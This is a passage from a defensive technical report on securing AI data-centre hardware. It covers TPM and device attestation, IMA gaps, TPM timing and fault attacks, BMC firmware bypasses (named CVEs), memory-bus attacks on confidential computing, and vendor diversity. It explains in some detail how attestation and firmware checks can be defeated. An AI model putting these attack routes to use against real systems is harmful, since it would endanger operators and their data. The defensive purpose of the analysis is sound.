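4. If everything matches, the operator adds the server to the inventory and stores its configuration as the baseline for later checks.

The team also tested whether the tools would detect a mismatch. In separate tests, Intel's program rejected a different machine's component file and the wrong platform certificate. After a virtual machine had been accepted, the team changed its virtual hardware, and the monitoring system reported the change. An HP laptop locked itself when someone removed its cover. For three Seagate drives, the team checked cryptographic identities and firmware hashes as well as serial numbers, but Seagate had to supply the expected hashes to the project directly.

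This is good evidence that the tools catch an ordinary part swap or a certificate from the wrong machine, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a skilled attacker. Diamond and colleagues state that their analysis was not a red-team exercise, and they describe no test with a part that someone had altered without changing its identity.

The design itself suggests what such a check would miss:

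- A part altered before the manufacturer issued the certificate. The certificate then describes the altered machine.
- A part with changed firmware or circuits that still reports its original model and serial number.
- An added component that does not announce itself, such as a chip that listens to a circuit.
- Any component that the certificate or the scanning program leaves out.

The last gap could be large in an AI server. Intel's program reads the motherboard, processor, memory, power supplies, drives and network devices, among other parts, but its list does not include accelerators. A buyer should ask which parts the certificate covers and order only if they include the accelerators. Diamond and colleagues left signed manifests of the expected boot firmware to future work, so a platform certificate alone does not provide the reference values for PCR 0.

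Repairs also create work, because a server no longer matches its certificate after a technician replaces a part. For some systems, the guide's solution is a delta certificate, which the owner signs to record the change. A DGX B200 has ten drives, so if 1% of drives failed each year, an operator with 1,000 of these servers would have to record about two drive replacements a week. Whoever can sign those records can also approve a malicious part, so the technician who fits a part should not be the one who approves it.

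### What a matching report can miss

Measured boot works only if the first code that runs is trustworthy. An attacker who controls that code can put the expected hashes into the TPM and then run something else, and the log and the quote will still match each other and the reference values. The usual defence is to have a component below the firmware check the firmware before it runs. In Keylime's example this component is the BMC, so an attacker who takes over the BMC may defeat the whole check. Some Intel and AMD processors can also verify the first part of the boot firmware themselves.

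An attacker can falsify start-up measurements without replacing the firmware. CVE-2026-97631, the network-boot flaw, let malicious code take control after the genuine firmware had recorded its own correct measurement in PCR 0. That code could then supply false measurements for the later stages.

Even accurate measurements show only which program a server loaded, not whether that program has flaws. Before the fix for CVE-2026-97631, the verifier's approved list would have contained the flawed firmware, so every affected server would have passed. After a fix, attestation can show which servers still run the old version, if the flaw does not let an attacker falsify the measurement of the firmware itself. Someone also has to remove the old version from the approved list, or the verifier will keep accepting it.

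Servers in an AI cluster may run for weeks between restarts, and their boot measurements do not change in that time, even if an intruder breaks into the running operating system. Requesting a new quote every minute would therefore confirm the same start-up each time without revealing the break-in.

#### Checking files while the server runs

Linux can extend the checks with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which hashes files as programs open or execute them and adds the hashes to PCR 10. Keylime can compare these hashes with a list of approved files. This catches an intruder who runs a new program from disk, but it misses some other attacks.

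Nicholas Wang of the University of Illinois described two of these gaps to the kernel's developers in 2025. The first is that IMA normally logs an unchanged file only once between restarts. If a file first runs from a folder that Keylime ignores, and someone then moves it elsewhere on the same file system, IMA does not log it again. Similarly, if an old program with a known flaw ran before an update, it can run again afterwards without a new entry. The second gap is that when a user passes a script to an interpreter such as Python, IMA may measure the interpreter but not the script. Measuring every file that programs read would cover this, but Wang expected it to be unmanageable and too slow.

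*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that an experimental study by Ruffin and colleagues found five weaknesses that let attackers evade IMA. According to *PDRIMA* (2025), a proposal for measuring protected environments on Arm processors, extensions of IMA still rely on an uncompromised kernel. An attacker who controls the kernel can stop it from taking measurements.

IMA therefore seems worth using against intruders with ordinary privileges, but it is weak against anyone who can exploit the kernel. A planned restart between large jobs would force an intruder to survive a new boot check, but the accelerators can't be used during the restart.

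#### Rented servers

A customer who rents a virtual machine usually gets a virtual TPM, which is software the cloud provider runs. Keylime notes that no certification programme exists for virtual TPMs and that most no longer have a chain of trust rooted in hardware. The customer then depends on the provider's whole infrastructure. An auditor who wants evidence about the physical server needs a quote from its physical TPM.

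### Attacks on the TPM itself

An attacker who extracts the attestation key can sign a quote with any PCR values, and the verifier cannot distinguish it from a genuine quote. How much access an attacker needs to extract the key depends partly on the kind of TPM. A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard or on a plug-in module, while a firmware TPM runs in a protected part of the main processor.

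| Kind of attack | Access for a discrete TPM | Access for a firmware TPM |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or changing messages on the way to the TPM | Physical access to its connections | Not possible this way, because there is no exposed connection |
| Measuring how long signatures take | Software on the server, or in some cases only a network connection | The same |
| Disturbing the power supply to force errors | Physical access, and an attack that works on that chip | Physical access to the motherboard for a few hours, in one demonstration |
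| Exploiting the protected area around the TPM | Does not apply to a separate chip | Possibly software alone, if that area has a flaw |

The best-known weakness of a discrete TPM is its connection to the rest of the computer. Researchers have repeatedly read disk-encryption keys from this connection with cheap equipment, because many systems send the keys unencrypted. Reading the connection does not reveal the attestation key, which stays inside the chip. An attacker who can change messages is more dangerous to attestation than one who can only read them, because they can replace the measurement of an altered bootloader with the expected one before it reaches the TPM.

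Timing attacks have affected both firmware and discrete TPMs. In *TPM-FAIL* (2020), Moghimi and colleagues showed that the time Intel's firmware TPM and a discrete STMicroelectronics chip took to sign varied slightly with secret values. They recovered a private key from the Intel TPM after about 1,300 signatures and from the STMicroelectronics chip after fewer than 40,000. They also recovered a server's identification key over a network by timing 45,000 connections. The discrete chip had passed a formal security certification, so certification doesn't guarantee that a TPM is free of this kind of leak. Both companies have fixed the flaw, but an operator still has to check that each server's TPM has the corrected version.

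A firmware TPM is only as secure as the part of the processor it runs in. Jacob and colleagues, in *faulTPM* (2023), broke into the secure processor of some AMD chips by disturbing its voltage and obtained everything the firmware TPM had stored. They needed two to three hours of physical access. Attackers have also extracted secrets from discrete TPMs by opening the chips and probing the circuits, but this takes specialist equipment and may destroy the chip.

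For a cluster in a guarded building, a discrete TPM seems the better choice, because a flaw in the processor's protected area does not expose the TPM's keys. It does require control over who can open a server, since a technician with a few minutes inside the case might attach a device to the TPM's connection. This is harder with a firmware TPM. Software can encrypt the secrets it exchanges with a discrete TPM, but this does not stop someone from replacing the early boot measurements.

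### What attestation costs

Most servers already have a TPM, so attestation needs little extra equipment. Schear, Cable and colleagues, who developed Keylime, blamed the slow adoption of TPMs on complexity, low performance and poor support for virtual machines. For a cluster of physical servers, performance now looks like the smallest of these problems.

A TPM normally signs a quote in a fraction of a second. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) reports that Keylime detected policy violations from quotes and IMA measurements in under a second. Each server has its own TPM, so signing does not slow down as the cluster grows. The verifier's load does grow, and with 1,000 servers each checked once a minute, it has to process about 17 quotes a second.

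The same study tested IMA on a demanding task, compiling the Linux kernel, and found no noticeable slowdown. The compilation ran as the root user so that IMA measured all of its files. AI training opens fewer programs but may read very large data files, so an operator should test IMA on its own workload and leave training data out of the measurements.

#### Keeping the reference values current

Reference values take more work, and Keylime provides a policy tool for creating them. The tool can create lists of approved files from a complete file system, an initial ramdisk or a software package repository, as well as policies for measured boot. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* advises creating the lists on an isolated machine. If the operator takes them from a server that an intruder has already altered, the verifier will accept the alteration as normal.

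The number of reference values a verifier needs depends on whether it checks only the final register value or each log entry. Suppose a cluster contains two versions of the shim, two of GRUB 2 and three of the kernel during an update, all recorded in PCR 4. Checking only the final value requires 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 reference values, one for each combination. Replaying the log and checking each entry requires 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. The gap widens quickly with more versions, and checking individual entries also shows which program failed the check.

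Updates need a fixed order. The operator adds the new hashes to the verifier, updates the servers in batches, waits until every server has restarted and then removes the old hashes. Healthy servers fail attestation if they restart with the update before the verifier has the new hashes, and the old-bootloader attack works again if nobody removes the old ones.

#### False alarms

*A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) points out that a verifier using exact hashes cannot tell a legitimate update from tampering. According to Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring*, a single measured file missing from the approved list puts the whole machine in a failed state. Sasaki and colleagues report that Ruffin and colleagues saw unexpected operating-system updates cause Keylime to fail healthy machines. Generating policies automatically from new packages reduced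 the problem. An operator can also turn off automatic updates and install packages only from an internal copy of the repository, so that the verifier receives every hash before installation.

Another remedy is for the software's maker to sign the hash of each file, so that the verifier accepts any file with a valid signature. This avoids most false alarms, but, like a policy on signing authorities, it also accepts old versions with known flaws, because their signatures are still valid. Signed hashes are probably a reasonable compromise for the thousands of ordinary files that IMA measures, while the verifier can still check the few start-up programs against exact hashes.

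Updating the attestation software can cause false alarms even when the servers' files haven't changed. In February 2025, GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, described a Keylime upgrade that could not read registrations from the previous version. This caused agents, the programs that send reports from each server, to fail. Operators should test updates to the attestation software as carefully as updates to the servers.

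False alarms are disruptive in AI clusters because many servers work on the same job. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected, and that a large system with almost no spare parts may sit idle if many checks fail. For example, if a job on 1,000 DGX B200 servers has to go back half an hour when one of them drops out, one false alarm wastes 500 server-hours, or 4,000 accelerator-hours. If every server were checked hourly and one check in 100,000 failed by mistake, the cluster would have a false alarm about every four days.

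The best time to enforce the boot check is before a server joins a job, because a failure then delays only that server. Boot measurements cannot change without a restart, so repeating the check often during a job adds little. An IMA alarm during a job deserves a quick look by a person before the server is stopped. But if the server holds secrets that an intruder could copy at once, waiting may do more harm than losing the computing time.

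## Checking the management controller, accelerators and network cards

A TPM quote covers only the code that the host processor ran at start-up. The BMC, the accelerators and the network cards have their own processors, and each starts from firmware that the host neither runs nor hashes. A server can therefore start cleanly and produce a valid quote while its BMC or a network card runs altered code. PCR 2 records the drivers that expansion cards supply for the host to run, but not the cards' own firmware.

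According to *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a BMC starts as soon as the server has mains power, before any host firmware runs, and stays on when the host is off. It has its own memory, operating system and flash storage, so reinstalling the host's operating system or replacing its disks leaves the BMC unchanged. It may also have access to the host. On one generation of HPE's BMC, researchers could read and write a 16 MB section of the server's memory from the BMC, and the host's operating system could not detect this. An attacker with that ability can wait until the TPM has recorded a clean start and then tamper with the host's memory.

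Network cards and accelerators also read and write the host's memory, within limits that the host sets. They share an internal management bus with the BMC, and Moore points out that this bus has no authentication. An altered network card might therefore attack the BMC and, through it, the host.

### How a device reports on its own firmware

The usual answer is to give each device its own root of trust and a key for signing reports. The details vary between makers, but a typical design works like this:

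1. When the power comes on, the device runs a small program in read-only memory. Nobody can change this first stage after manufacture.
2. The first stage loads the firmware and checks the maker's signature. It compares the maker's public key with a hash in fuses, which the factory can set only once. Fuses can also hold a minimum version number, so that the device refuses old firmware with known flaws.
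3. The first stage combines a secret unique to the chip with the hash of the firmware to produce a signing key. It also issues a certificate for the key that records the hash. Altered firmware gets a different key and a certificate with a different hash.
4. The verifier sends a random number. The device returns its firmware hashes and signs them together with that number. The messages follow SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard from the industry group DMTF.
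5. The verifier traces the device's certificate back to the maker and compares the hashes with the maker's reference values.

SPDM standardises the messages, but the device's maker largely chooses what to measure. One network card might report a single hash for its main firmware, while another reports a measurement for every small processor on the card. A buyer should ask for the list of measurements, because "supports SPDM" on a data sheet does not show what is measured.

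The BMC often collects these reports, since it is already connected to the other devices. An altered BMC could not forge a report without the device's key, but it could withhold one or substitute a genuine report from another device of the same model. To detect such a substitution, the verifier has to compare each device's certificate with the operator's inventory.

Ruiloba Portilla (2025) explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that a device that only checks signatures has to keep the maker's public key from being overwritten. A device that signs reports must also keep a private key secret, because anyone who extracts it can forge reports. Like a TPM quote, a device's start-up hashes don't reveal an intruder who exploits the firmware later.

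### What Caliptra and NVIDIA's GPU reports cover

Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into processors, accelerators and network chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced it in 2022. It has its own small processor and read-only memory, and it starts before the rest of the chip's firmware. It checks its own code, then stores hashes of the other firmware for a signed report. In the first version, the surrounding chip has to supply many of those hashes, so how much firmware the report covers depends on how thoroughly the chip maker has connected Caliptra to the rest of the chip.

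Because the design is public, outsiders can search it for flaws, but they can't easily confirm that a finished chip matches it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists comparing a scan of a chip's layout with its design files among the research problems that still need work.

NVIDIA introduced GPU attestation with the H100 as part of confidential computing, which protects a workload from the owner of the machine. Each GPU has its own private key and a certificate from NVIDIA. The verifier requests a signed report, checks that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificate, and compares the report's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values for the installed firmware and driver versions. An operator can run this check locally with NVIDIA's open-source software or use NVIDIA's online service. Either way, the reference values come from NVIDIA, so someone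 who could both sign altered firmware and publish matching values would defeat the check.

| Report | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| TPM quote | Start-up code on the host processor | Firmware running on the BMC, GPUs and network cards |
| Caliptra report | Caliptra's own firmware, and the chip firmware that the maker has chosen to measure | Every other chip in the server |
| NVIDIA GPU report | One GPU's firmware and security settings, including firmware that the driver loads into the GPU | The host, the BMC, the network cards and the other GPUs |
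| Network card report over SPDM | The card's firmware, as far as the maker measures it | The rest of the server |

A DGX B200 needs eight GPU reports as well as reports from its switch chips, network cards and BMC. An operator that will run its GPUs outside confidential-computing mode should confirm before buying that it can still get the GPU reports. In a 2025 talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne described the existing tools as a patchwork and called for precise standards, without which regulators cannot require such reports and states cannot make agreements about them.

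### Flaws in BMC firmware

A BMC should reject any update that its maker has not signed. Supermicro's update files contained a table of the parts that the signature covered, and an attacker could change the table so that altered code escaped the check. NVIDIA's security researchers found the first flaw of this kind, and Supermicro published a fix in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) then described a way around that fix, CVE-2025-7937, and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products, CVE-2025-6198.

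The second flaw also bypassed a root-of-trust feature that Supermicro advertised for the board. At start-up, that feature checked only the BMC's bootloader. The BMC's kernel runs next, but its signature was checked only when someone installed an update. Ivanov installed an altered kernel on a real board, and it ran. A device that checks all its firmware at every start would have caught the change even though the update check had failed.

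CVE-2024-54085 let an attacker log in without a password to servers running MegaRAC, the BMC software that AMI supplies to more than a dozen server makers. The flaw was in MegaRAC's implementation of Redfish, the newer standard for managing servers over a network. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* confirms it on HPE's Cray XD670, a server for eight NVIDIA GPUs. An attacker could create an administrator account, alter firmware or force endless restarts.

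| | Supermicro: CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198 | AMI MegaRAC: CVE-2024-54085 |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Administrator access to the BMC | A network connection to the BMC's Redfish interface, or access from the host |
| Does it survive reinstalling the host? | Yes. The altered firmware is in the BMC's own flash storage | The login flaw installs nothing itself, but firmware that the attacker then alters would survive |
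| Known exploitation | None in the US government's assessments of September 2025 | Yes, by June 2025 |
| Later findings | Two more ways around the fixes, which Supermicro patched in January 2026 | A US government listing as exploited, three months after disclosure |

The public records for Supermicro's two flaws, GCVE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) and MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), contain the assessments, and both also rate the technical impact as total. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the AMI flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025. Its alert describes no incident, so it is unclear whether the attackers altered any firmware or only used the login.

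#### Three rounds of repair

Supermicro's second set of fixes also failed. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, bypassed both, which led to CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* notes that an attacker without a BMC login could exploit CVE-2025-12007 by tricking an administrator into installing a malicious firmware file. Supermicro lists more than 100 affected products and says it knows of no malicious use. Some boards need an intermediate firmware version before they can install the fix.

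Ivanov reviewed the January 2026 patches and considers the problem solved, including the risk of someone reinstalling a vulnerable older version, but he has two reservations. Supermicro kept the same signing keys, so only the new checks prevent that downgrade. On one of the two boards he examined, the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker with full control of the BMC could bypass it. An earlier check on that board ran in a protected environment.

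Owners of some boards had to update every BMC three times in about a year, and after each of the first two updates they had reason to think they were safe. Attestation could have exposed an altered kernel if the board measured it at start-up, but the vulnerable official firmware would have matched its reference values throughout.

#### Attackers already use BMCs

Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes CVE-2024-54085 as the first BMC flaw in CISA's catalogue. Attackers had used BMCs for years before that. Moore lists the JungleSec ransomware in 2018 and iLOBleed, an implant that researchers found on HPE BMCs in 2021. iLOBleed could wipe the host's disks on command. When an administrator tried to update the BMC's firmware, iLOBleed simulated the update and stayed in place. The firmware version that a BMC reports is therefore weak evidence that an update worked.

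Getting into a BMC has also become easier. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that Moore's 2026 research confirmed 123 vulnerabilities across eight vendors. Once the new flaws were known, the share of BMCs that an attacker could enter without cracking a password rose from about 12% to about a third on internal networks, and from about 8% to 21% on the public internet. The internal figures come from customers of runZero, the security company Moore co-founded, so the share in AI clusters may be higher or lower.

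Some of the flaws are in OpenBMC, an open-source project whose code is used by several makers, including NVIDIA in its BlueField network cards and Supermicro in its newest servers. runZero disclosed an OpenBMC login bypass on 15 September 2026 in *Lights Out* (todb, 2026). The main reassurance about Supermicro's firmware flaws was that an attacker needed administrator access first, and these login flaws weaken it.

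Moore's team also used language models to take apart and examine 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors. The work used 38 billion tokens in one month. If others can repeat this, operators should expect more BMC flaws to be found and more frequent updates.

### Attacks on the memory bus

Confidential computing relies on the processor to encrypt a workload's memory and sign a report about the protected environment. A customer checks the report before sending any secrets. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on this protection. Each used a circuit board placed between a memory module and the motherboard, and the researchers assumed that the attacker also controlled the host's software.

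| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester and colleagues) | DDR4 | About $50 | Read and changed protected memory on Intel processors; made an altered virtual machine pass AMD's attestation |
| *WireTap* (Seto and colleagues) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key, which can sign forged reports |
| *TEE.fail* (Chuang and colleagues) | DDR5, the newer type | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel attestation keys and forged reports; extracted other signing keys from protected AMD virtual machines |

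WireTap and TEE.fail exploited memory encryption that always produces the same encrypted value for the same data at the same address. Someone who records the memory traffic can recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them. Battering RAM secretly redirected memory accesses. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can sign a report for a machine that has no protection, and the customer's verifier will accept it.

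TEE.fail also undermined NVIDIA's confidential computing without taking a key from a GPU. NVIDIA's protection depends on a genuine protected environment on the host processor, which an attacker can imitate with a forged processor report. A customer may then send a model to a machine whose owner can read it.

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA exclude physical attacks of this kind from the threats their confidential computing is designed to stop. This limit is reasonable for a company that owns its cluster and guards the building. It is much less satisfactory for a customer who rents servers, because the provider has physical access and is one of the parties confidential computing is supposed to keep out. RAND's weakest attacker, OC1, could afford the equipment, although it took specialists to develop the attacks.

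The attacks do not expose a device key that never leaves its chip, as in Caliptra and NVIDIA's GPUs, so an operator's checks on GPU and network card firmware are still useful. Someone also has to open the server to insert the board, normally with the power off. An unexplained shutdown together with a broken seal would be a good reason to inspect the memory slots.

### Security inside the chip or beside it

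Researchers disagree about how far to rely on security features inside AI chips. Much of this debate concerns states that want to check each other's compliance with AI agreements, where the owner of the chips may be the one cheating.

Baker and colleagues see severe security problems with on-chip features, including suppliers that one side does not trust, and warn that owners may need to replace insecure chips. Replacement may be necessary because nobody can patch a flaw in a chip's circuits or its read-only first boot stage after manufacture. At an assumed $30,000 each, replacing the 8,000 accelerators in 1,000 DGX B200 servers would cost $240 million.

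Baker and colleagues think separate devices could be the best option for existing hardware. One kind would copy the traffic between chips and compare it with what the owner claims to be running. Another would measure power use, while a small trusted cluster repeats parts of the work. Makers could design these devices mainly for security and replace a flawed one without replacing the accelerator. But many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested, and the strongest traffic monitors would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Baker and colleagues also think on-chip features could eventually give the most precise results, so they recommend combining several kinds of check.

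Aarne would start from the features chips already have, link the reports from individual devices into a system for the whole data centre, and add tamper-evident cameras and access records. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) go further in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They propose putting each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, open-source processor that monitors all traffic entering and leaving the chip. Opening the enclosure would erase the keys. They think demand for better model security and US export controls could motivate much of the work on the key components.

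If such an enclosure worked, it would also block the memory-bus attacks. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, treat protection against physical tampering by states as an open research problem.

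The two proposals are similar, since the second processor in the enclosure is also separate from the AI chip. They differ mainly in how much one has to trust the AI chip maker's own security, and in whether the owner can add the protection to chips already in use. An operator looking for intruders in its own cluster should use the on-chip reports, which exist today and cost little. The case for separate hardware is stronger for an outside auditor who suspects the operator, because the operator can open any server at leisure.

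### What an operator can check

#### Inventory

A DGX B200 contains at least 30 devices with their own firmware: eight GPUs, two switch chips, eight network cards, ten drives and two management controllers. A cluster of 1,000 of these servers therefore has at least 30,000. The inventory should record each device's model, serial number, slot, firmware version and certificate, if it has one. A script can collect most of this through the BMCs and might take one person a week or two to write and test. It also has to query the network cards that NVIDIA's newer firmware list omits.

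#### A separate management network

Every BMC should be on a network that neither users' jobs nor the internet can reach. For 1,000 servers, this takes 21 switches with 48 ports each, plus cabling and a guarded gateway for administrators. The switches alone would cost about $42,000, assuming $2,000 each. They should also stop BMCs from communicating with each other. Eclypsium warns that an attacker could otherwise send commands to every BMC on the same network segment and keep all the servers restarting.

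Some BMCs share a network port with the host. An administrator can switch between the shared and dedicated ports with a command, so the operator should check the setting regularly. Every BMC also needs its own password. Express Computer's *A 20-year-old flaw just exposed thousands of data centers* describes a 2026 scan in which more than 30% of the password hashes captured from exposed BMCs matched common words or predictable factory formats.

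Network World recommends Redfish over the older IPMI protocol, which has design flaws that date from 2013 or earlier. This is sensible, but the AMI flaw was in Redfish, so the management controller still needs to be isolated whichever protocol it uses.

Isolation does not protect the connection between the host and the BMC inside the server. On OpenBMC systems, Moore found that an intruder with full control of the host could use an internal channel called KCS to create BMC accounts without a password. Operators can turn this channel off or restrict it, but they then lose some maintenance tools that run on the host.

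Customers who rent whole GPU servers usually can't make these changes. They can ask whether the provider's management network separates one customer's servers from another's, and whether the provider reinstalls and checks the BMC firmware between customers.

#### A firmware baseline

The baseline is the list of firmware versions and hashes that the operator accepts. New servers often arrive with old firmware, so the operator should update them on a quarantine network before recording the baseline. The firmware images and their hashes should come directly from the maker. After every restart, repair or update, the verifier compares each device's signed report with the baseline, ideally before the server joins a job.

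Some devices can't produce a signed report, so the operator has only the version number the device gives, which altered firmware can fake. A technician can instead read the flash chip with external equipment, but this is slow. If it took two hours per server, checking 100 servers with eight accelerators each would take 200 hours of labour and, with the servers switched off, 1,600 accelerator-hours. If an attacker had altered 10 of the 1,000 servers, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 65% of the time, and a sample of 10 about 10% of the time. Direct reading is therefore most useful for servers already under suspicion, or for a sample from each delivery, because one compromised shipment may contain many altered machines.

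#### Physical seals

Numbered seals on the server's cover make it harder to add a memory-bus device or replace a card unnoticed. The seals cost little, but inspecting them costs more. At two minutes per server, checking 1,000 servers takes about 33 hours, so a monthly inspection would occupy one person for most of a week. Each repair inside the case also requires a new seal, a photograph and an entry in the inventory.

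Seals don't prevent entry, and a skilled attacker may be able to refit a seal after opening it or replace it with a copy. They work best with cameras and with cover sensors that alert a separate computer, because an intruder then has to defeat all three. As with replacement parts, the technician who opens a server should not be able to issue the new seal alone.

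## Buying from several vendors

Firmware checks rely on the server maker's own keys and reference values. If an attacker inside that company could sign altered firmware and publish matching values, all its servers would pass these checks. Buying from several vendors limits how much of a cluster one such attack can reach. The benefit depends on how the operator uses the other vendors' machines and how much the vendors' products have in common.

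### Splitting the work or repeating it

"Vendor diversity" can mean two arrangements. In a split fleet, each vendor's machines do different jobs. For example, one vendor's servers might train models while another's answer users' requests. With repeated jobs, machines from different vendors do the same calculation, and the operator accepts the result only if their outputs agree.

Buying servers from several vendors limits the damage from an attack on one vendor's machines. If three vendors each supply a third of the servers, an attacker who disables one vendor's machines stops a third of the fleet, as long as no job runs across several vendors' machines. But this also gives an attacker three companies to target instead of one, and it doesn't reveal wrong results, because no other machine has done the same work.

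Transport systems have long run the same job twice and compared the results. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs ran on different microprocessors. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways turned the signals red when two programs disagreed. Comparing two machines can reveal that something is wrong, but a third is needed to suggest which machine is at fault. An AI operator using this method also has to pay for each calculation two or three times.

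Neither splitting a fleet between vendors nor repeating jobs on different vendors' hardware protects model weights well. A thief needs only one machine that holds a copy, and repeating a job puts the weights on every vendor's machines. In a split fleet, though, the operator can keep the most valuable weights on one vendor's servers.

### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose an operator buys equal numbers of servers from three vendors, and each vendor has a 0.05 probability of being compromised while the cluster is in use. This figure is an assumption to make the arithmetic easy, not an estimate.

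If each of three vendors independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the probability that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%. The probability that all three are compromised is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each vendor's risk comes from a cause that affects all three, such as a flaw in firmware they all use. In a common-mode failure like this, one cause defeats several supposedly independent components at once. The shared cause has a probability of 0.005, and each vendor's separate risk falls to about 0.045 to keep its total at 0.05. The probability that all three fail is then 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.045³, or about 0.0051, which is about 40 times higher than with independent risks.

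| | One vendor | Three vendors, independent risks | Three vendors, a tenth of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one vendor compromised | 5% | 14.3% | 13.4% |
| At least two compromised | Does not apply | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Whole fleet compromised | 5% | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| Average share of servers compromised | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Buying from three vendors instead of one leaves the average share of compromised servers the same, but it makes the operator much less likely to have every server compromised and much more likely to have a third of them compromised. This suits an operator that must keep some service running. It is worse for an operator mainly worried about theft if every server holds the weights, because a thief needs only one compromised server.

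For repeated jobs, the second row matters most. To win a majority vote, an attacker has to control machines from two of the three vendors and make them return the same wrong answer.

Adding a fourth vendor exposed to the same shared cause would lower the risk to the whole fleet only from 0.51% to 0.50%. Removing the shared cause would lower it far more. Assuming independence is also optimistic for deliberate attacks, because an attacker who needs to compromise all three vendors will try all three.

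### What different servers have in common

Servers with different brands often contain parts from the same suppliers. The market shares below come from four sources:

- TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) covers foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies.
- The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) gives Counterpoint Research's figures for DRAM, the main type of working memory.
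- UDN's *信驊BMC晶片 出貨看增*, a 2026 Taiwanese news report, gives Morgan Stanley's estimate for BMC chips.
- Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion*, cover server sales for the research company IDC.

| Part | Main suppliers | What a second server brand changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% of foundry revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Usually little |
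| Memory | Samsung 38%, SK hynix 29%, Micron 21%, CXMT 9% of DRAM revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Little, unless the buyer specifies the maker |
| BMC chip | Aspeed, about 70% of BMCs for CPU servers | Depends on the model |
| BMC firmware | AMI's MegaRAC, OpenBMC or the server maker's own | Depends on the model |
| Boot firmware | AMI, Insyde and Phoenix, all building on EDK II | The supplier, but often not the underlying code |
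| Assembly | Contract manufacturers selling directly to customers 53.9%, Dell 13.4%, Supermicro 6.1%, Lenovo 5.1%, HPE 3.5% of server revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Possibly only the label, if both brands use the same factory |

TSMC's figure covers all kinds of chips. Zeng (2026) of IDC, who uses a broader definition of the market, expects TSMC to have a 44% share in 2026. TSMC's share of AI accelerator production is probably higher than either number. Zeng names NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom as customers for the most advanced chip production, which TSMC leads. A cluster that mixes NVIDIA and AMD accelerators is therefore likely to depend on TSMC for both.

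AI accelerators are becoming more varied. SEMI, a chip industry association, cites a forecast that servers with application-specific chips, such as those cloud companies design for their own use, will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. But different designs can still come from the same factories. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both released chips made with their newest production processes before TSMC did, but its examples are a PC processor and a phone chip rather than AI accelerators.

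Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked DRAM placed close to the processor. Kim (2026), in *삼성 이어 마이크론도 HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파*, reports that NVIDIA's chief executive said Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were all qualified to supply the newest generation. Servers of the same model may therefore contain memory from different makers, and a buyer who chooses rival accelerators may still get memory from a single maker.

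Aspeed's share of BMC chips seems stable, since Taipei Times (2024) also put it at 70%. If two server models each independently had a 70% chance of using an Aspeed chip, both would use one about half the time. Nuvoton, an alternative supplier, expects new cloud customers (Liu, 2026, *Nuvoton expects BMC shipments to expand in 2027 as CSPs, startups join*). The BMC's firmware needs a separate check, because two different chips can run the same software.

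A different boot-firmware supplier may not help either, because its firmware may share the same code. A representative of the UEFI Forum, which maintains the UEFI standard, called EDK II the predominant reference solution for implementing it, according to Infobae. Even Project Mu, Microsoft's hardened version of EDK II, contained the network-boot flaw CVE-2026-97631.

Shared code is more dangerous than a shared factory. A flaw in shared code is already present in both products, although an attacker may have to adapt the attack to each one. Someone at a shared factory who wanted to tamper with two different chips would have to alter two designs. Sharing a memory supplier probably matters even less, since a memory chip has no direct network connection and runs no operating system. An operator with limited time should therefore check firmware and signing keys first, then the BMC and network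 cards.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In the 1980s, many engineers hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and a majority vote decides the output. The gains are largest when the versions fail independently, and Knight and Leveson tested whether they did.

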